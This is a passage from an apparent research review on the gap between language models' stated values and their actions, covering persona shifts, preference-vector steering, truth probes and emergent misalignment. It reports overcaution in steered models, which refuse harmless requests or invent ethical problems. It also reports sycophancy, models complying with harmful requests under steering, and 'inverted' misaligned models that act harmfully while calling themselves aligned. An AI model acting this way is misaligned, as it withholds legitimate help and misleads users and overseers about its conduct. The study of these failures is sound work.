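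None of these experiments measured a say-do gap, because the researchers didn't compare a model's stated values with its actions at different points on the axis. The three models were also well behind the leading ones and didn't reason before answering. A shift along the axis may not always be a change of persona, either. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a similar axis and found signs that the difference between the Assistant and a role-played character partly overlaps with the difference between the Assistant and a story. Some of the drift could therefore be the model starting to treat the conversation as fiction.

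In the case of the flattered writer, the results mostly suggest that the model's persona didn't change. Requests for editing kept the models near the Assistant persona, and asking whether a story is ready for agents is a similar request. Emotional disclosures did move them away from it, but mentioning two years of work is a mild disclosure. Shah and colleagues also found that models flatter users even as the ordinary Assistant.

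Long stretches of ordinary work may have effects that 15 turns are too few to show. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took snapshots of a real coding session of thousands of steps. At each snapshot, they asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as what their favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. One model denied having preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. In 17 of the 23 models, answers became less like the usual Assistant's by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

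Here, the context changed what the models said about their own preferences. A questionnaire at the start of a fresh conversation may therefore poorly predict even what a model would say a few hours into a job. But Ding and colleagues don't conclude that a hidden persona had changed. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. A brief reminder of how the Assistant should answer reversed the change, but results from control reminders suggested that other interruptions might also reverse it. The same Assistant may just have become less guarded.

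### Inventing a persona for every result

A critic can object that the persona explanation fits any result. If one persona always acts on a value and another never does, researchers can explain any rate they observe by saying that the first persona produced that share of the replies. For example, if a model is honest 62% of the time, they can say that the honest persona wrote 62% of its replies.

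The experiments with insecure code are open to a similar complaint. If the models had stayed harmless, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the training made the Assistant careless and not malicious. Other results would have been harder to explain if they had gone the other way. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. It would have been hard to argue that old bird names suggest a modern speaker.

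To answer the objection, researchers need independent evidence of which persona is replying. Zhang and colleagues don't provide any, since they can't observe persona selection directly and instead infer it from the model's general course of action, such as whether it asks for missing information or answers straight away. That is reasonable for training a model, but using it to explain why the model asked would be circular. The Assistant Axis is better for this purpose because researchers can record a model's position on it before the model acts.

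Another independent source of evidence is the base model, which is the model before post-training. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if post-training mainly selects existing personas, the base model should reveal a lot about how the chatbot behaves. Researchers could give the base model the general question about honesty and the writer's request, and see which characters it produces for each before looking at the chatbot's replies.

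A fixed set of personas also has to account for many behaviors at once. Suppose the principled persona in the earlier example admits its mistakes 80% of the time and the indifferent one 20%, and that the price is unrelated to admitting mistakes. If mentioning the price lowers the principled persona's share from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of mistakes the model admits should fall from 74% to 38%. If it stays at 74%, that change of persona didn't happen. A defender could add a third persona that gives up the value when there is a price but admits mistakes as readily as the principled one. That persona would need separate evidence, because otherwise it would be hard to distinguish from the principled persona responding to the price.

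## Does anything that weighs options stay the same when the persona changes?

When a model gives up a value that it would have to sacrifice a lot to keep, its behavior alone often can't show whether one persona weighed the sacrifice or another persona took over. Researchers can also look inside the model. If each persona evaluates options in its own way, a change of persona replaces the whole process by which the model chooses. But if personas share a way of evaluating options, it survives the change and might be part of what the trade-off explanation calls an attitude. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a shared process in two models anyone can download, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

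### Finding a preference inside a model

They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition math problems and harmful requests that chatbots usually refuse. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it complete whichever it chose. They then used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility ranking to these choices. The model had not been told to play a character at this stage, so the ranking reflected the preferences of its default Assistant persona.

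Next, they recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each task's text. These activations are a list of several thousand numbers. A probe predicts the task's utility by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced the utilities of 4,000 tasks. They use the name "preference vector" for the direction these weights define in the space of activations. The further a task's activations lie along this direction, the higher its predicted utility.

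The probe's predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at about 0.87 on tasks it hadn't seen, and at 0.83 when those tasks came from a topic missing from its training data. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about did worse, so the preference probe probably does more than recognize popular subjects.

Tests that kept the task the same and changed the preference are more convincing. When researchers prompted the model with "you adore cheese" or told it that it hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe picked out the matching task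 from 50.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tried steering. While Gemma processed a pair of tasks, they added the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

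Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a language model has something like a common currency, an internal scale on which it compares unlike options to choose between them. The result goes beyond what a utility ranking can show, because consistent choices fit on a scale whether or not the model used one to make them.

Anthropic found related evidence in a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by asking which activity it would prefer in every pairing of 64 activities. The more strongly an activity activated the pattern for "blissful", the more the model preferred it (a correlation of 0.71), while the pattern for "hostile" had the opposite relationship (−0.74). Steering with the "blissful" pattern raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 Elo points, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. But Claude only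 stated preferences and didn't carry out any of the activities, and the experiment didn't change the persona.

### An evil character and five others

Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's persona with prompts, one of which told it that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and presented replies carrying out the requests as the model's own. Then they applied the Assistant's probe to the activations at the end of each reply.

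With Gemma as the Assistant, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. With Gemma as Kross, it scored them 1.15 points higher, in line with what Kross would prefer, even though it was trained only on the Assistant's choices. For the probe on the text-encoding model, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't reverse, so the wording of the prompt alone is unlikely to explain the change. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the difference only shrank toward zero.

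The main comparison used seven personas with different preferences: the Assistant, Kross, a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers fitted a separate utility ranking for each.

Kross's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, but the predictions of the probe trained on the Assistant correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its correlation should have been close to −0.146. In all 42 combinations of training a probe on one persona and testing it on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

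A correlation of 0.243 is still weak: it accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, whereas the same probe accounts for about 75% of the variation in the Assistant's. The probes' predictions also stayed closer to the preferences of the persona they were trained on. Among the six characters other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of its training persona, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. One would expect this if the personas share something that is hard to isolate from a single persona's choices.

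Steering gave a clearer result. The researchers could shift every character's choices using the vector from the Assistant. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% with the strongest negative steering to about 95% with the strongest positive.

### One scale, different tastes

Gemma's personas seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating options but not the resulting preferences. Beckmann and Butlin, who also worked on the probing study, suggest a reason in a footnote to their paper on where the mind in a language model might be. A model has limited capacity, so it can represent more if its characters reuse the same circuits and only a few directions distinguish them. If that is the reason, a larger model might keep its personas more separate.

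Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to all the personas. If one hidden agent were playing every persona, probes trained on different personas might lean toward the same tastes. Once the researchers accounted for the personas used in training and testing, the probes' predictions leaned most toward the mathematician's tastes, followed closely by those of the Assistant, Aura and the strategist. They found no clear sign of a common preference, although this test would have missed a hidden agent whose tastes resembled those of none of the seven personas.

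The Assistant and Kross disagree about harmful tasks, so the model as a whole has little in the way of a stable attitude. But a way of comparing options stays the same when the persona changes. In the Rasch formula, the personas might share the procedure that subtracts δ from θ while each has its own θ.

That would fit the version of the trade-off explanation in which each persona makes its own trade-offs. A persona can only trade one thing for another if it can compare them, and steering suggests that Gemma's personas can. The study came closest to testing a trade-off with prompts that gave the model conflicting tastes. For example, a prompt said that the model loved cheese and found math tedious, or the reverse, and one of the tasks was a math problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which taste should take priority. Changes in the probe's score still matched changes in the model's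 choices, with a correlation of 0.88, so a single score reflected how the model had settled the conflict.

But the researchers never varied an option's drawbacks, so it remains unknown whether a drawback lowers the option's score on this scale. The slacker persona is the most concerned with one drawback, effort. Its probe predicted its own persona's preferences more accurately than any other probe did, but was the worst at predicting the other personas' preferences. The probe may have been tracking how demanding a task is, which matters much more to the slacker than to the others.

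In the case of the flattered writer, a principled character and an encouraging friend could use the same machinery to score a candid reply and a flattering one, and reach opposite conclusions. A single Assistant could also use that machinery and score candor lower when the writer is hopeful. Finding shared machinery therefore doesn't settle whether the model shifted personas or made a trade-off.

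### Liking a task or playing the part

These results may only show that the preference vector measures obedience to the persona prompt. Kross's prompt states that he wants to cause harm, so a harmful task may score high simply because it complies with the prompt. If so, the personas would share nothing more than a tendency to follow instructions.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

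- Steering could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If the vector strengthened obedience to his prompt, positive steering should have pushed him toward the harmful task whichever task they applied it to.
- Steering still worked when they moved Kross's description to an earlier message. His chance of choosing the steered task ranged from 10% to 90%.
- Other researchers had trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be particular characters, with no persona prompt to obey. A probe from the ordinary model still predicted these characters' preferences better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest. For a character that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice, the similarity was −0.14 and the probe's correlation was 0.25.
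- When they steered the Assistant in open-ended conversation, strong negative steering made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, and strong positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it. Neither is obedience.

They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out. For instance, the vector might mark an option as suited to the current role. Adding it to a harmless task would then make that task look like something Kross would do, so he would choose it.

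For most of the characters in the study, liking a task and finding it in character are nearly the same thing. They differ when a character does something it dislikes, as when an honest editor gives bad news despite hating to. The candid reply would score low on liking but high on staying in character. The trade-off explanation is about cases like this, and a study of which tasks personas prefer can't show which score the vector represents.

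Even if the vector does represent liking, a persona's preferences could be fictional, though they depend on the persona either way. Williams leans toward thinking they are fictional, because a few internal directions seem to determine which persona is active. That is more like a person keeping in mind the goal of playing a part than like having a personality.

### Does a role change beliefs too?

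A model's actions also depend on what it treats as true. If each persona brought its own beliefs, a shared mechanism for weighing options would be working from different premises. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, scaling the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Then they measured how far each persona's false beliefs moved toward 1.

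A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it hardly changed the model's internal representation of truth. The researchers also compared three kinds of training. One used 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, used a written description of the character's voice and worldview. The third produced emergent misalignment, the broad malice that training on insecure code can cause. To test the models' commitment to a false claim, the researchers presented it as the model's own statement, then told the model that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

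| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models trained on in-character answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character. They defended 65% of the true statements that their character would have accepted. So ordinary role play mostly changes what a model says, while emergent misalignment also changes what it treats as true.

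The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, rather than from old scientific errors. When Sturgeon and colleagues matched the amount of training in a separate comparison, emergent misalignment still had the larger effect. The probe may also measure how plausible a statement sounds. It only weakly predicted which individual claims a model would defend, with an average correlation of 0.21.

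Longer conversations can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Its accuracy on questions about the conversation's subject fell from 78% to zero, and its internal representation of the true and false answers reversed. Its accuracy on basic science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

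In both studies, general knowledge mostly stayed the same when the models took on a role. The studies differ on claims central to the role, perhaps because a long conversation establishes a role more firmly than a short prompt does, or because the models differ. This difference matters in the case of the flattered writer, where the quality of the story is central to the conversation. If the chatbot still represents the story as dull while praising it, it is giving up honesty for something else. But the praise is mistaken and sincere if the chatbot, as the encouraging friend, represents the story as wonderful.

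A persona's evaluations can change while its beliefs stay the same. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the preference probe went from scoring true statements well above false ones to scoring them well below. A liar needs to know what is true to avoid saying it, so the model's beliefs about the facts need not have changed.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a fixed direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The preference vector had the same effect under every persona, which is some evidence that it kept its meaning. But the personas came from short prompts, and a long conversation would be a harder test.

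### How far the result extends

Steering with the preference vector worked only on Gemma. The probe predicted preferences slightly better on Qwen than on Gemma, but in a small trial, steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Qwen sends different tokens through different parts of its network, which may make steering in a single direction less effective. Or Qwen may not use this direction to choose.

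Even in Gemma, removing the preference vector from the activations left 98–99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction changed 4–25% of them. Adding the vector can determine a choice, but other directions must carry enough information for Gemma to make the same choice without it. Williams concludes that the vector is at most part of the mechanism. Although personas share this vector, it may not be what usually determines their choices.

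The sharing may also depend on how a persona arises. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, and the Assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). The sadist's probe also failed to predict the Assistant's (0.05). Half of the training examples were of the kind that produces emergent misalignment, so the result fits the finding that such training changes a model more deeply than role play does. But a probe did carry over to the malicious version of Llama, and the seven-persona comparison used Gemma, so the failure could also be due to the model or this particular character.

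Prompted personas are more relevant than trained ones to most say-do gaps, because a model's parameters don't change between a question about its values and a task. But a paragraph describing Damien Kross is a much stronger cue than a message from a hopeful writer, and nobody has shown that the smaller persona shifts in ordinary conversation change preferences in the same way.

Most of the choices were also between tasks, such as writing a comic story or a phishing email, and preferring harmless work isn't the same as being honest when honesty hurts. Two experiments came closer to testing moral conduct. In one, positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In the other, a routine request contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Positive steering on that passage suppressed the warning Gemma would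 otherwise have given, and negative steering on harmless versions made it invent problems 49% of the time. The preference vector can therefore affect whether a model speaks up, but the researchers changed the evaluation themselves by steering. They didn't test whether a model's own evaluation changes in this way when speaking up would disappoint someone.

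## Does one disposition lie behind both words and acts?

The trade-off explanation assumes that a language model's words and acts express a single attitude, an assumption built into the Rasch model, which places both on one dimension. In its simplest form, the persona explanation assumes that each persona acts the way it talks. Researchers have tested these assumptions by comparing language models' statements with their behavior under matched conditions and, more recently, by changing the models' internal activations.

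### Letting a model decline to choose

Part of the measured gap comes from how researchers ask. Chiu and colleagues made models pick one of two values even when they had no clear preference. Such picks are close to coin tosses, and a ranking built from many of them will disagree with any other ranking, even if the same attitudes lie behind both. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of statements × reliability of choices)

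A ranking's reliability is its correlation with a second ranking obtained in the same way. If the true correlation between two rankings is 0.8 but each has a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.4.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, but sometimes let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The rankings excluded those answers.

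| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Forced choice | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 supports the idea that a single attitude lies behind both words and acts. When Llama definitely preferred one value to another, its choices in the dilemmas mostly matched that preference. More capable models also showed closer agreement (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), though not when the researchers forced them to answer every question. But the 0.7 covers only strong preferences. Models declined to choose in at least 48% of the comparisons between values, and some declined in all of them.

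The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret. Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral 3 8B declined to choose in nearly every dilemma. A model that declines 95% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 150 for ranking 16 values, so a correlation near zero may mean only that too few choices remain. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis. A model also sometimes has to act without a clear preference. The chatbot given the dull story has to send the writer some reply, whether or not it ranks honesty above kindness.

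They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. If describing priorities led a model to adopt a character who acted on them, this should have narrowed the gap. It did so slightly for a few models but widened the gap for many, including all the Claude models. Sixteen values may be too many to follow at once, since in earlier work they cite, a similar prompt helped more with three values than with six.

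### One conversation or two

Personality questionnaires are an even worse guide to behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and self-control, then set them tasks from psychology. In one card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty. In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion.

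Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50%. The researchers then told the models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire answers changed enough to reliably identify which models had received the instruction, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

That seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that more agreeable characters usually flattered users more. But Shah and colleagues compared characters with one another, whereas Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the default Assistant. If the Assistant already flatters users more than the average character does, telling it to be agreeable may not increase its flattery much.

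The questionnaires may also have been too general. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific act at more than 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore used the theory of planned behavior to ask about intentions toward one particular act, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model and task they collected 54 pairs of self-report and behavior, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the model's word choices, and whether the questionnaire described, say, a cautious or a bold way of playing. They then checked whether the model behaved differently in settings where it reported different intentions or attitudes.

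The table shows these correlations when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones. The last column shows how closely a model's behavior in one arrangement matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | One conversation | Two conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
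| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. The higher figure is about the same as the correlation between people's intentions and their behavior. For broad personality traits, tested in the same way, the correlation was no higher than 0.07 on any of the first three tasks.

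For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behavior disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar (0.59), so their behavior had changed. A model that has just rated a policy of standing firm or giving way tends to follow that policy while the questionnaire is still in its context. The original link of 0.47 was therefore mostly priming, the influence of earlier text on a later response, rather than a sign of a lasting attitude. Schwarz would predict this, because he thinks people form their attitudes on the spot.

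This is only weak evidence against a lasting attitude toward flattery, because changing a random seed is not like moving from one person to another. If a model had the same attitude in all 54 settings, its self-reports and behavior would vary only by chance, and the correlation would be zero even if the trade-off explanation were true.

Assigned personas provide the missing variation, and Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 of them, using the same description in both conversations. The models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. Two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had kept a reliable link across conversations without personas, and no other model gained one when personas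 were added.

That is a problem for the simple persona explanation. The researchers assigned the same character both times, so a change of character shouldn't explain the gap between words and acts. Perhaps the task made the model revert to the Assistant, while the questionnaire did not. If that didn't happen, the character acted inconsistently with its own answers.

The implicit-bias task is a problem for the cost explanation. Models paired names from different social groups with flattering or unflattering words, and stronger intentions to be fair went with more stereotyped pairings. A high behavioral cost can weaken the link between words and acts but can't reverse it, because a stronger attitude makes both more likely. But the scoring may exaggerate the reversal. The researchers reversed the sign of the behavioral score to match each version of the questionnaire, so a model with a constant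 bias could get a negative correlation just by endorsing the fair version more. Even then, its endorsement of fairness would not predict how it acts.

Some statements do predict behavior in a separate conversation. When Slama and colleagues asked models how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with each model's ranking of those recipients at 0.80 to 0.91. But the models were judging the same recipients both times, whereas a model asked about standing firm isn't told about the dilemma or the user who will later disagree.

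### Steering words and acts

Correlations like these can't show whether words and acts have a common source inside the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for one by steering four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added the same direction, at the same strength, to a model's activations while it filled out a questionnaire and while it played a game. If one attitude toward risk shaped both its answers and its play, some direction should have made the model describe itself as bolder and play more boldly.

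They had two games, the card game and one in which each pump of a balloon earns more money but may burst it. They also had two questionnaires, one about personality in general and one about willingness to do risky things. To get each direction, they usually recorded the model's activations in two opposite conditions and took the difference. They did this in nine ways, which fall into four families:

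- **Task instructions** to take or avoid risk, such as telling the model to turn over as many cards as possible.
- **The model's own choices**, which separated situations where it played boldly from those where it played cautiously.
- **Descriptions of a risk-taker**, such as somebody who seeks thrills, with no mention of the games.
- **General personality profiles**, such as outgoing and imaginative, with no mention of risk.

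The table gives the median effect of each family, in units of the typical variation among random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it exceeded 3.5 units.

| Source of the direction | Effect on play | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality questionnaire) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
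| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions changed the models' self-reports but had no real effect on their play in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions from the models' own choices had a very large effect on play and almost none on self-reports.

Only the task instructions seemed to affect both words and acts, and most of their effect on play came from a shortcut. Telling a model to turn over as many cards as possible also tells it to name a large number. The researchers removed 12 such shortcuts from the steering directions, including ones for large quantities and for the wording of the task. The directions from the instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on play, compared with 74% for the directions from the models' choices.

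The directions that changed play were also nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles) to those that changed self-reports, so moving a model along one barely changes its position along the other. This alone would be weak evidence, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal too, but directions that affected the same kind of output were much better aligned with each other. Removing what the two sets of directions shared left the effects at 92% to 102% of their original size.

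Because of this separation, the researchers could make a model play more recklessly while describing itself as more careful. They combined one direction that changed play with one that changed self-reports. When both pointed toward risk, or both away from it, play and self-reports moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, play and self-reports moved in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

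In the Rasch model, one more point of attitude adds one point to the log-odds of every act, easy or difficult. This rules out the obvious defense of the difficulty explanation, that steering strengthened the attitude enough to change easy words but not difficult acts. The researchers still found this pattern when they measured the effects in log-odds, and the descriptions didn't affect play even when the steering was up to eight times as strong.

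The simple persona explanation doesn't fit the results any better. One of the directions came from the model's own replies while it acted as a bold, risk-seeking character, so it represents a persona at least as closely as anything else in the study. If the explanation were right, adding this direction should have made the models both talk and play boldly, but it didn't make them play boldly.

Even a model's actions alone may not reflect a single attitude toward risk. In one game the model turned over cards, and in another it pumped a balloon. A direction derived from its choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If the same attitude lay behind the choices in both games, more of the effect should have carried over.

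These results come from small models, one trait and single decisions with no real stakes. The researchers may also have missed a common direction, or the models may represent an attitude in a way that no single direction captures. Words and acts do share some later processing. When the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, rather than only from the steering vector, the effects shrank much more, to between 32% and 61% of their original size. But part of this shared processing may be for producing a numerical answer, which has nothing to do with risk.

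### Self-descriptions that fit any AI

If a model's statements about itself don't come from whatever guides its acts, they may come from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) present evidence for this in *Strangers to Themselves*.

The researchers measured behavior on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each test had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or college subject, and they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its rates, and calculated how well the predictions tracked the differences between conditions. They studied six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran the leading ones with and without reasoning.

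| What the prediction used | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
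| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Even when a model was shown the test items, its answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Each model's answers also fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 versus 0.27). When Claude Sonnet 4 read another model's record, it predicted that model's behavior better than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 versus 0.19).

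On factual questions, nearly all the models did poorly on the same subjects, so general knowledge about AI was enough to predict a model's results. But on tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so good predictions required knowledge of that particular model. Even after Blandfort and Pawar allowed for noise in the measured behavior, the best self-predictions reached only about 27% of the correlation that a perfect predictor could have achieved. The leading models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, although the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

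Models answered differently about themselves in one respect, giving rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. The trade-off explanation can account for this, since a model gives up nothing by describing itself in a flattering way.

The trade-off explanation has a harder time accounting for answers that fit every model equally well. Predicting a behavior isn't the same as endorsing it, so a model could sincerely value honesty while misjudging how often it will be honest. But the trade-off explanation treats a model's words as evidence of its own attitude, even though saying them requires little sacrifice. If one model's answers describe another model just as accurately, they provide little evidence of either model's attitude.

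A small part of the self-predictions seemed specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for other models' behavior, predictions from the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behavior. They caution that this correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Emergent misalignment offers a strong test of whether a character talks the way it acts. If training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes the Assistant broadly malicious, the Assistant should also describe itself differently. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the affected models rated themselves as more harmful than before, and that the ratings fell again after further training reversed the misalignment.

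Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the answer depends on the training data. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each copy a description of a well-behaved AI and one of a harmful AI, and asked which it resembled more.

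| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful reply in ten | Chose the harmful AI as more like itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the last three "inverted" personas because they behave harmfully but describe themselves as aligned. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but less extreme pattern.

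In another test, a model had to pick which of two replies it would be more likely to give: its own, or one the original Qwen had written to be harmful if the model's was harmless, and vice versa. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The copy trained on risky financial advice picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time. Since one reply was always more harmful than the other, the test shows which kind of reply a model picks as typical of itself, not whether it can recognize its own writing.

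The inversion is only partial. On a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), the inverted copies rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-descriptions moved in the same direction as their behavior, but not far enough for them to choose the harmful description.

The persona explanation could still hold if the inverted copies are playing a liar, since a single deceitful character can act badly and describe itself as good. Someone who secretly adds security holes to other people's programs would be unlikely to admit to being harmful. But these copies gave openly harmful answers to ordinary questions, which fits poorly with a character trying to hide its harmfulness. This explanation would also need independent evidence, such as signs in the activations that the model represents its self-description as false.

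In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful replies from harmless ones was nearly orthogonal to the direction separating self-descriptions as misaligned from self-descriptions as aligned. This was true in every copy, including those trained on risky financial, medical and sports advice, whose words matched their acts. So a model can describe itself accurately without representing its self-description and its behavior in the same way. Its training may simply have changed both.

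### Separate routes

These results suggest a third explanation of the say-do gap, the separate-routes explanation. It holds that the processes that produce a model's statements about its values are largely different from those that produce its acts. A model learns from pretraining and post-training how an AI assistant describes itself. It also learns, from many rewarded examples, what to do when someone asks for feedback or gives it access to a tool. These lessons may conflict, and if they do, the model's acts will not match its stated values, even when acting on those values requires no trade-off and its persona stays the same.

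The difference from the cost explanation is easy to write down. Give words and acts separate attitudes, θ-words and θ-acts:

log-odds of the statement = θ-words − cost of the statement

log-odds of the act = θ-acts − cost of the act

The cost explanation is the special case in which the two attitudes are equal. In the cycling example, an attitude of 1 and costs of −2 and 2 gave 95% for the statement and 27% for the act. The percentages are the same if the statement and the act both have a cost of −2 but θ-words is 1 and θ-acts is −3. We therefore can't tell a costly act from a second attitude by observing how often a model says one thing and does another.

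Intervening on the attitude can show whether one disposition lies behind both words and acts. If there is only one attitude, raising it by a point moves the statement from 95% to 98% and the act from 27% to 50%. If steering raises only the attitude behind the words (θ-words), the act stays at 27%. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues found essentially this when they steered models with descriptions of a risk-taker.

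In the case of the flattered writer, the chatbot may have said that honesty matters more because that is what AI assistants say about themselves. It may have praised the story because users rewarded praise during training. We would then learn no more about this chatbot from its answer about honesty than from a statement on the developer's website.

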